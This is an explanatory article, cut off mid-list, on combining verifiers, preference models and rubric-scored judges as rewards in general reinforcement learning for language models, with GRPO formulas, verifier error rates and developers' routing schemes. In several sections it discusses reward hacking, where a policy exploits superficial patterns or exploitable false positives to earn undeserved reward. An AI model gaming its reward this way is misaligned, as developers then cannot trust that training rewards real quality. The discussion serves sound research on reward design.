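# Combining verifiers, rubrics and preference models in general reinforcement learning for language models

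## The general RL stage and the mathematics it uses

A large language model is first pretrained on a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model named George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and Senator John McCain, and ended with remarks about the Gregorian calendar. A further-trained version named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

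That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. But the model practices only on answers already chosen as good, so it gets no feedback on which of its own attempts are better or worse. Reinforcement learning (RL) provides that feedback. The model produces its own answers, something scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

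Most developers now apply RL first to reasoning, using mathematics and programming problems whose results a program can check. They then run a general RL stage, which trains the model on many kinds of task at once, including following instructions, conversation, writing and using tools. This stage often includes some mathematics and code so that the model keeps its earlier gains.

### One batch, four kinds of task

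The general RL stage exists because many prompts have no checkable answer. Suppose a batch, the set of prompts used for one update, contains four prompts.

One is a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program compares the model's final line with that answer and returns 1 or 0.

Another prompt asks for a 14-line poem about a harbor. A program can usefully check the number of lines, but it cannot judge whether the poem is any good. If the reward depended only on the line count, a model could earn it by writing any 14 lines.

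In the customer-service task, the model talks with a simulated customer over several turns and has to look up an order, apply the shop's refund rules and change a record. A program can then check the database to confirm whether the right refund went through, but the database does not show whether the model was curt or explained the decision badly.

The last prompt comes from someone who wants advice on leaving a job to care for a parent. It has no answer key, so training has to rely on people's judgment of which reply is better, or on an imitation of that judgment.

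RL on reasoning problems covers the first of these and largely leaves out the others. This matters because most of what people ask for is not mathematics. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers were sending. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, the tasks that are easiest to score automatically, made up about 18%. Those figures predate coding agents, so today's shares must be different, but people still ask for poems and advice.

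### Policy, rollout, reward and the KL penalty

The *policy* is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, or in the customer-service task, one complete trajectory including tool calls. The *reward* is a number normally given once, at the end of a rollout, for the whole response.

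Two sources of reward are enough for now. A *verifier* is a program that checks a response against a rule, a known answer or a set of tests. A *preference model* is a model trained on human comparisons of responses, and its output is a single number. (Most papers call it a reward model. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, stretches that term to cover verifiers too, which is one reason to avoid it here.)

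If reward were the only thing that counted, training could push the policy toward text that scores well and reads badly. The usual brake is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, typically the model as it stood when the stage began, and β sets the strength of the brake. For a single rollout the KL term comes down to the logarithm of a ratio: the rollout's probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the reference. If the policy has become 20 times likelier to produce some response, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.05 the response loses 0.15 from its reward.

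Ouyang and colleagues added this term to keep the policy from over-optimizing the preference model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations that train with verifiers set β to zero. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong dropped the penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because training on long chains of reasoning moves the policy far from its starting point anyway. In his 2026 course, Lambert discusses a viewer's comment that gives another reason: a verifier's reward is the ground truth itself, not a proxy that the policy can over-optimize.

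That second argument suits the mathematics problem better than the poem, because a line count is as much a proxy for the poem's quality as a preference model's score is. There is also some evidence against the argument. In *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained with verifiers at several values of β. As β fell, the policy moved further from its reference, and its average benchmark score usually dropped. A general RL stage has the mathematics problem and the request for advice in the same batch, so a developer cannot choose β by considering only one of them.

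### The advantage

A raw reward is a poor guide for updating the policy because it doesn't account for how likely the policy was to succeed. The policy can learn a lot from passing a problem it nearly always fails, but nothing from passing one it always solves. The older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), handles this by training a second large network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the second network. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, introduced GRPO for a mathematics model, and the same formula is still standard in papers such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

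GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The *advantage* of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. With four rollouts and a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the possible groups look like this:

| Rewards | Mean | Std | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
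| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone success gets a strong push upward, and a lone failure gets an equally strong push downward. Only relative differences within the group matter, so the last column would stay the same if a pass were worth 10 instead of 1, or a fail −1 instead of 0.

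Every token in a rollout then takes on that rollout's advantage. For each token the algorithm computes ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled, and maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

averaged over tokens and rollouts, minus the KL term if there is one. The clipping keeps each step small. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.01 and belongs to a successful rollout earns no further credit once its probability reaches 0.012.

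Nothing in these formulas depends on where r_i came from. It can be a verifier's 0 or 1, or a preference model's 3.7. This indifference is what makes a mixed batch possible in the first place: the four mathematics rollouts compete with one another, the four poems compete with one another, and all of them contribute to the same update. (Whether they contribute in sensible proportions is a separate problem.)

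### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rollouts in a group pass, or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, but implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result zero.) Zero advantages give a zero gradient, so apart from any KL penalty, the prompt has no effect on the policy, even though generating its rollouts used compute.

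Uniform groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent rollouts is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that it solves one time in twenty, a group of 16 gets all zeros about 44% of the time, and a group of four does so about 81% of the time. Easy problems often produce groups of all ones, and these become more common as the policy improves. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with a perfect score kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch.

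Their remedy, which they call dynamic sampling, is to draw more prompts than the batch needs and discard those on which every rollout passed or every rollout failed. They added their techniques one at a time, and this last one raised their model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points. It was the largest gain in the series, though it may depend partly on the techniques added earlier.

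*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering is most likely to discard the hardest prompts, which shifts training toward problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that filtering also increases the average push against wrong answers much more than the average push toward right ones. On a hard prompt, most wrong answers are in groups where every answer failed, so they ordinarily receive no penalty. Removing those groups leaves only the wrong answers that are penalized, which raises the average penalty. The policy then learns mainly to avoid its past mistakes, and only weakly to repeat its rare successes.

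Sampling the same prompt until the group contains both a pass and a fail doesn't help much either. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that a rollout passes. That is 3 rollouts when p is 0.5, about 20 when p is 0.05, and about 100 when p is 0.01.

In the four-prompt batch, the mathematics problem and the refund task can produce no update, because all the rollouts for a prompt may receive the same score. The poem and the request for advice will nearly always produce one, because a preference model's scores have several decimal places and almost never tie. This is true whether or not the differences between their rollouts are meaningful.

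### How a preference model learns to score

People are inconsistent when they score text out of ten. One person often gives a seven to text that another gives a five, and the same person's scores may drift over an afternoon. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers avoid this problem by showing people two outputs at a time and asking which is better.

Turning such choices into a score takes an assumption about how they arise. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

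P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_c is the response that the person chose and y_r the one that they rejected. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of one point gives 73%. The preference model itself is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss,

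loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

averaged over all the comparisons. If the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. Every comparison in their data was also between responses to the same prompt, so a poem and a piece of advice that both score 3 are not necessarily equally good. GRPO suits these scores because it also compares responses only with others to the same prompt.

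### From preference models to verifiable rewards

RL for the first assistants relied on preference models alone. OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) set the pattern of supervised fine-tuning, then training a preference model, then RL against that model with PPO. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments by ranking four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. A single preference model then scored responses to every kind of request. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a model of their preferences is an indirect way to check whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is correct.

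In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues kept the same training objective but replaced the preference model with a verifier. A correct response earned 10 and anything else earned 0. They called this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a name still in use and usually shortened to RLVR. They acknowledged that earlier work had used answer checking to improve mathematics alone, whereas they made it one component in training a general-purpose assistant. Their roughly 30,000 prompts reflect that aim. Half came from two collections of mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

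The gains were modest and mostly where one would expect them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 81.1% to 82.4% on exact instruction following. Its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.7 to 65.1, while the 70-billion-parameter model's average did not change.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, write that large-scale RL on reasoning became the centerpiece of post-training in 2025. By then verifiers worked well on problems with checkable answers, but they still could not judge a poem. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a study from Meta, argue that even in mathematics neither a verifier nor a learned score is enough alone, because a strict pass-or-fail check rejects some correct answers and gives no credit for partial progress, while a learned score is graded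 but sometimes rates a wrong answer highly.

So developers needed both kinds of reward, but simply adding them together had worked poorly. When Lambert and colleagues added a preference model's scores to the verifier's reward on grade-school mathematics, the trained model did worse than with the verifier alone, and its results on other benchmarks became noisier. Tao and colleagues also found that naively blending the two tended to make training unstable.

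## The kinds of reward and the mistakes each makes

A general RL stage can use rewards from verifiers, preference models, reference-based judges, rubric-scored judges and generative reward models. All five take a prompt and a response and return a number, but they differ in their other inputs and in how they compute the number.

### Five sources of reward

A verifier is a program. In mathematics, as Tao and colleagues describe it, the program turns the final answer into a number or a symbolic expression, simplifies it and compares it with the known answer:

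ψ(x, y, y_ref) = 1 if y is equivalent to y_ref given x, and 0 otherwise

where x is the prompt, y the response and y_ref the known answer. For code the program runs tests instead.

A reference-based judge also uses a known answer, but a language model compares the response with it. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, needed one because they were training on exam questions. Only 60.3% of their mathematics questions, and 45.4% of those from a mix of college subjects, had single-number answers that rules could check. Their judge reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 or 0. They also tried a graded reward based on the probability of the judge's verdict, so a 1 with probability 0.8 gives a reward of 0.8, and a 0 with probability 0.8 gives 0.2. Two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, agreed closely on these questions (Cohen's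 kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was above 0.86). That is encouraging, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

A preference model reads no reference answer and no rule, only the prompt and the response.

A rubric-scored judge is a language model that reads a written list of criteria and decides which of them the response meets. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, describe a typical way to combine the verdicts:

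score = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of criterion i, and c_i is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the harbor poem might give weight 1 to having 14 lines, 1 to staying in the harbor, 2 to using specific images and 2 to an ending that adds something. A poem that meets everything except the last criterion scores 4/6, or 0.67.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or ranking. It may read a reference answer, a rubric, several responses side by side, or only the prompt and one response.

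| Source | What it reads besides the prompt and response | What produces the number | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A rule, a known answer or tests | A program | 0 or 1 |
| Reference-based judge | A reference answer | A language model's verdict | 0 or 1, or a probability |
| Preference model | Nothing | A language model with one numerical output | Any number |
| Rubric-scored judge | Written criteria | A language model's verdict on each criterion | A weighted share from 0 to 1 |
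| Generative reward model | Varies | A language model's written assessment | A score, grade or ranking |

The categories overlap because their names describe different properties. "Rubric-scored" refers to the standard a judge applies and "generative" to how the judge works, so a judge that reasons in writing about each criterion in a rubric fits both categories. One rubric can also mix methods. For example, a program can count a poem's lines while a language model assesses its images.

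A generative model can also act as a verifier. One of the checkers that Tao and colleagues tested, general-verifier, is a language model trained to reason in writing about whether an answer is right. A reward of 0 or 1 can therefore come from a language model instead of a program. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes RL on mathematics, science and code in which "judge models or evaluation systems" supply the binary rewards.

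### What counts as a mistake

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, compares the reward a source gives with the reward its designer intended. A false positive is a reward for a response that should have failed, and a false negative is a rejection of one that should have passed.

Suppose the answer key has "1/2" and the response ends with "0.5". A program that compares them as strings returns 0, which is a false negative. A program that converts both to numbers returns 1, and a reference-based judge would very likely accept the answer too. A preference model isn't given the key, so its score depends on how convincing the whole solution looks.

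The poor 14-line poem is harder to classify. The line counter returns 1, which is correct by its own rule and is an error only if the developer wanted a good poem rather than just 14 lines. In that case, the output is a false positive that no improvement to the counter will remove, because the fault is in what the developer chose to check. The rubric above would give this poem 2/6 if it stayed in the harbor and had no other merit. That is a better reward, provided that the judge can recognize a stock image. Similarly, a check of the last line accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which is a mistake only if the developer meant to reward the reasoning.

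A judge can also misapply a clear criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example from a coding session. A hidden instruction told the assistant never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When the user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The right answer was no, because the assistant had cited the rule, but the judge answered yes on the grounds that the assistant had kept the key secret.

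### Error rates on hard-to-check mathematics

Tao and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 250 mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. Half of them, mostly olympiad questions, have answers in complicated formats that tend to cause false negatives. The other half are problems that human experts considered difficult and Llama 3.1 8B solves less than 5% of the time. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B) answered every problem, giving 750 responses.

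They tested three rule-based checkers, one generative verifier and AceMath-7B-RM. The last is built like a preference model, though most such models for mathematics learn from problems with checkable answers rather than from general human preferences. Its score has no fixed range, so they counted a response as accepted if its score reached a threshold, and they tried four different thresholds.

In the table, recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepted, and precision is the share of accepted responses that were correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepted.

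| Checker | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (rules) | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| math_verify, verl version (rules) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| math_verify, library version (rules) | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| general-verifier (generative) | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
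| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The percentages imply that 386 of the 750 responses were correct and 364 were wrong. The strictest rule accepted only 40 responses, 39 of them correct, and so rejected 347 correct ones. The best rule accepted 264 correct responses and no wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM at its loosest threshold accepted 354 correct responses and 169 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 cut the wrong ones to 66 but also lost 113 of the correct ones.

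A rule-based checker's accuracy depends heavily on how it is set up. For example, the library version of math_verify failed when one answer was a list and the other was a set. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

These figures should not be read as typical, since the problems were picked to cause trouble. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers on ordinary mathematics average 86% to 93% recall with at least 99% precision, but on general science questions their recall falls to between 35% and 58%. AceMath-7B-RM can also be too strict. On a different set, in which the wrong answers were synthetic corruptions, it accepted only 2.0% of the wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Developers therefore have to measure errors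 on the responses that the policy actually produces, rather than assume that rules are always too strict and learned models too lenient.

### What each error does to training

If two of the four rollouts in a group are correct but one of them has its answer in an unusual format, a strict rule that rejects that format gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, and the rejected correct one gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones. Training then makes a correct solution less likely. If the unusually formatted rollout is the only correct one in its group, all four rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

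A false positive, by contrast, reinforces a wrong answer. If all four rollouts are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how these pushes add up over a whole run. They define

J = recall − false positive rate

and show that, in expectation, a correct rollout's advantage exceeds a wrong rollout's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, the policy improves, and noise mainly slows it down. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and the change from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as predicted.

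J is positive for every row in the table above. If each prompt had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole sample, the expected gap would be 2.0 for a perfect checker, 1.43 for the best rule, 0.99 for AceMath-7B-RM at its loosest threshold, 0.91 for the library version of math_verify and 0.44 for the strictest rule. By this measure, AceMath-7B-RM at that threshold gives a slightly better training signal than the library version of math_verify, even though it accepts nearly half of all wrong answers, because math_verify accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects most of the correct ones.

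That comparison assumes that errors occur at random among right answers and among wrong ones. Real errors often depend on a feature of the response, such as its format or opening phrase, and a policy can learn to produce a feature that earns undeserved reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, because exploitable false positives can halt or ruin a training run even when they are rare at first.

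It is less clear whether false positives or false negatives do more harm when the model can exploit neither. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates in runs scored by unit tests. The peak reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, 0.878 with the rates swapped, and 0.781 with both at 50%. These results mostly come from one random seed per setting, and the paper says they don't establish a general preference for precision over recall.

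Artificial errors may also behave differently from those of real checkers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives that arise naturally from weak test suites for code. Across three families of models, the share of reward going to wrong programs fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a few tasks that the developer could have identified in advance.

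Tao and colleagues' training runs suggest that false negatives can hurt training. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 48.2 on four benchmarks with easily checked answers. After training on 2,000 hard-to-check problems, the model scored 47.4 with a rule-based verifier as the reward and 55.1 with AceMath-7B-RM. On 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, the verifier led to the higher score, 58.3 against 56.4 for AceMath-7B-RM. The better source of reward therefore depended on the prompts, even within mathematics.

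### GLM-5 on rules, outcome models and written assessments

The *GLM-5* report describes the strengths and weaknesses of the three types of reward used in its general RL stage. Rule-based rewards are precise and easy to interpret, but they cover only what a developer can express as a fixed rule. Outcome reward models give low-variance signals and train efficiently, but the policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit in this way, but their scores vary more.

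The rule-based rewards are what this report calls verifiers. *GLM-5* contrasts an outcome reward model, which scores a finished response, with a model that generates text. Preference models also score finished responses, although *GLM-5* does not say that its outcome models learned from human comparisons.

A preference model gives the same poem the same score every time, but a generative reward model's scores can vary because it samples its assessment. The assessment may mention a weak ending on one run and omit it on the next, so the same poem gets a 6 and then an 8. Under GRPO, a two-point difference can turn a positive advantage into a negative one.

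*GLM-5* gives no error rates for the three kinds of reward it describes, and its claim that generative models are harder to exploit is open to doubt. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics study in which simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score stayed robust. Generative models may still be safer for open-ended writing, but the claim needs testing for each task.

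### Scoring one response or comparing two

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of learned reward on research reports that AI agents had written after searching the web. Each of their 331 items contains two to four reports on one question, similar in length (within 10%) so that a judge could not just pick the longest. On pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the best single-number reward model chose the better report 68.1% of the time, and the best generative judge, GPT-4.1, did so 91.9% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the answer key, because generative judges with rubrics produced the original rankings and people removed only the cases where they disagreed completely.

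The generative judges did so well only when they compared reports side by side. When they scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points. They tended to give everything an 80 or an 85, so good and mediocre reports often tied. In side-by-side comparisons, though, changing the order of the reports moved accuracy by as much as 7 points.

This is awkward for GRPO, which needs a number for every rollout. One solution is to compare each rollout with the same fixed answer. The Chinese developer MiniMax did this when training its reasoning model MiniMax-M1. For prompts with no correct answer, such as creative writing, a generative reward model compares the policy's response with a reference answer and returns −1 if the response is worse, 0 if the two are similar and 1 if it is better. MiniMax collected candidate references from its own and other developers'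 models and chose among them with a Swiss-style tournament. When preparing the reward model's training data, it also looked for verdicts that stayed the same when it swapped the order of the two answers.

The reference here sets a standard of quality, so a response can be completely different from it and still score 1. MiniMax also used its generative reward model in the more usual way, to grade on a five-step scale how well a response agrees with a known answer. It did this for science and other factual questions whose correct answers can be worded differently. For instructions with checkable constraints, a program tests the constraints and the model assesses quality.

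A drawback of a three-valued score is that all the rollouts can tie. If all four harbor poems beat the reference, they all score 1 and every GRPO advantage is zero, just as when every rollout passes a mathematics check. The advantages are also zero when the reference is so strong that every poem loses to it and scores −1. The comparison is informative only while the reference is about as good as what the policy writes.

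### Judges outside mathematics

Peng and colleagues ran the largest of these 2026 tests of rubric-scored judges on agents' work. They collected 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an output and a criterion. Some outputs were research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens, and others were full records of coding agents at work, averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labeled every pair and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the disagreements. Eighteen language models judged the same pairs.

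The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output does not meet. A judge that always answers yes therefore scores only 50%. The best judge scored 94.7% on research reports, and a different one scored highest on coding, with 89.4%. The human reference scores were 94.5% and 90.5%, so the best models were about as reliable as the people. Many other models were less reliable, with seven of the eighteen scoring below 78% on coding.

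When judges were wrong, they usually accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or added requirements the criterion did not contain. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and more lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. Changing the judge may therefore change what the policy learns, even if the two judges have similar overall scores.

Small error rates also add up over a rubric. If a judge is wrong on 10% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on a ten-item rubric 65% of the time. Checking several criteria in one call saves money, but in coding tasks, every tested model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. A majority vote over three to five runs helped, though it cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

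Peng and colleagues removed criteria that call for subjective preference, so their results apply much more to questions like whether an agent ran the tests than to whether a poem's images are fresh. Older judges struggle even on concrete instructions. In *RubricEval* (2026), which covers 3,486 verdicts on instruction following, GPT-4o, once a widely used judge, scored only 55.97% on the hard subset.

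Programs that check agents' work also make mistakes. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a model-based judge over about 1,000 records of agents operating a computer, and the judge disagreed with the rule-based check on 71 of them. People who re-examined those cases without knowing the source of each verdict agreed more often with the judge. Some rules didn't allow for a valid way of finishing the task. Rules also go out of date, for example when the task is to look up a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one.

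## Deciding which reward scores which prompt

A developer with several sources of reward has to decide which of them will score the responses to each prompt. This choice is called *routing*. It is separate from weighting, which sets how much each score counts when two or more sources score the same response.

If a developer using GRPO sends a mathematics problem only to a verifier, doubling the verifier's weight doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also doubles. If the developer sends the problem to a preference model instead, however, a polished wrong solution can outscore a terse correct one, and the update then favors the wrong solution.

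### DeepSeek-V3: a rule wherever one will do

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is an early example of a simple routing scheme. Its RL prompts covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering, and DeepSeek divided them into three groups.

DeepSeek used a rule wherever one could check the answer. The policy had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could find it. For programming problems from the LeetCode website, a compiler ran test cases. If a question had a known answer with many possible wordings, a reward model judged whether the response matched it. If there was no definite answer, as in creative writing, the reward model scored the response based only on the question and the response itself.

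The same reward model therefore judged responses against a reference on some prompts and without one on others. DeepSeek trained it from a fine-tuned checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3. The preference data included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, and DeepSeek reported that this helped against reward hacking. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used judgments from DeepSeek-V3, combined by vote. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better response, a vote over six judgments scored 89.6, compared with 87.0 for a single judgment.

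DeepSeek preferred rules because a policy has trouble manipulating them, but that is a good reason only if the rule also recognizes correct answers. On the hard-to-check mathematics problems that Tao and colleagues collected, a rule was available for every prompt, yet training with a learned score produced a better model than training with the rule.

Prompts with an answer key may also benefit from two reward sources instead of one. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for questions about images, compared a rule, a learned reward model and a hybrid of the two on training prompts that all had known answers. The hybrid starts with an exact-match check and combines it with the learned model. It gave the most consistent improvements.

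### Qwen3: over 20 tasks and three kinds of reward

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, went through a reasoning RL stage and later a separate general RL stage. The reasoning stage needed no routing because each of its 3,995 prompts came with a verifier. The general stage covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, to improve five broad abilities.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Reward that Alibaba links to it |
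|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Meet requirements on content, format, length and structured output | Rules |
| Format following | Turn its reasoning on or off when the user's flag asks for it, and mark off the reasoning from the answer | Rules |
| Preference alignment | Be helpful, engaging and natural on open-ended requests | Preference model |
| Agent ability | Call tools correctly over several turns in a real environment | Not stated |
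| Specialized scenarios | For example, answer accurately from retrieved documents | Not stated |

Three kinds of reward score these tasks: rules, a reference-based judge, and a preference model for prompts that have no reference answer.

This is close to DeepSeek's split, but Alibaba used different models for the last two jobs. It prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an existing general-purpose model, to act as the reference-based judge. Only the preference model needed human preference data.

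A policy can satisfy a line counter with any 14 lines, so Alibaba's claim that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking is too strong. The format flags also show that routing by task is sometimes too coarse. If someone asks for advice on leaving a job and turns reasoning off, a rule can check whether the model followed the flag, but only a preference model or a judge can score the advice.

Later Qwen models kept the rule-based rewards and changed the learned ones. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that also reads images, describes two kinds of reward for general RL instead of three: rules, and scores given by Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3. The tasks include captioning, reading documents and telling the time from a clock. The report also describes general RL as an inefficient way to fix rare faults. This is because a reward can only penalize a fault that appears in a rollout.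 Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, building composite reward models for specific tasks to train an image generator.

### Seed1.5-VL: settings that follow the route

A prompt's route can affect much more than which reward scores it, as in ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, a 2025 model that reads images and text. Its training used a variant of PPO, and each rollout went through these steps.

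1. ByteDance labeled each prompt as general or verifiable according to its task, then shuffled the two kinds together, so that every batch contained both.
2. The policy wrote its reasoning and then a solution, with markers between them. If the response broke this format, its reward was zero.
3. For a general prompt, the training code cut out the reasoning and passed only the solution to a generative reward model. This model compared the solution with a reference, either a known answer or the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. The reward came from the probability it gave to its verdict.
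4. For a verifiable prompt, a program scored the answer. For mathematics it converted the answer to a symbolic expression and compared it with the key, and for instructions about images it used text patterns.
5. A single *critic*, the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, served both kinds of prompt. This was possible because both rewards ran from 0 to 1. ByteDance started the critic from the reward model's weights and trained it alone for 100 steps first.
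6. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.00001 on general prompts and zero on verifiable ones.

ByteDance hid the reasoning from the reward model so that the policy would be free to explore more effective ways of reasoning towards a good solution. Hiding it also prevents convincing-sounding reasoning from raising a solution's score. But nothing then penalizes bad reasoning that happens to lead to a good solution.

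The split KL penalty is one way to avoid choosing a single β for a mixed batch. ByteDance wanted some protection against reward hacking on prompts scored by a learned model, and free exploration on prompts scored by a program. But the protection was slight, since a response that had become 20 times as likely as under the reference model would lose only 0.00003 from its reward.

ByteDance also varied the number of rollouts by route, sampling one response for each general prompt and four or eight for each verifiable prompt, since harder prompts need more exploration. This arrangement works with PPO because the critic supplies the comparison for a single rollout, whereas GRPO needs other rollouts in the group to compare it with.

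### One instruction that needs two sources

Suppose a user asks for a 14-line poem about a harbor, without the word "sea". A program can check the line count and the banned word, but the rest needs judgment. Using only the program or only a judgment-based reward would leave out part of what the user asked for.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, deal with such cases by preparing a reward for every prompt before training starts. A small model labels the prompt's task type, choosing a general category when unsure, and GPT-5 uses the label to help write a weighted rubric. Another model picks out the constraints that a program can check and writes code to check them. During training, each response gets up to three scores between 0 and 1:

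- s_c, the share of the code checks that it passes
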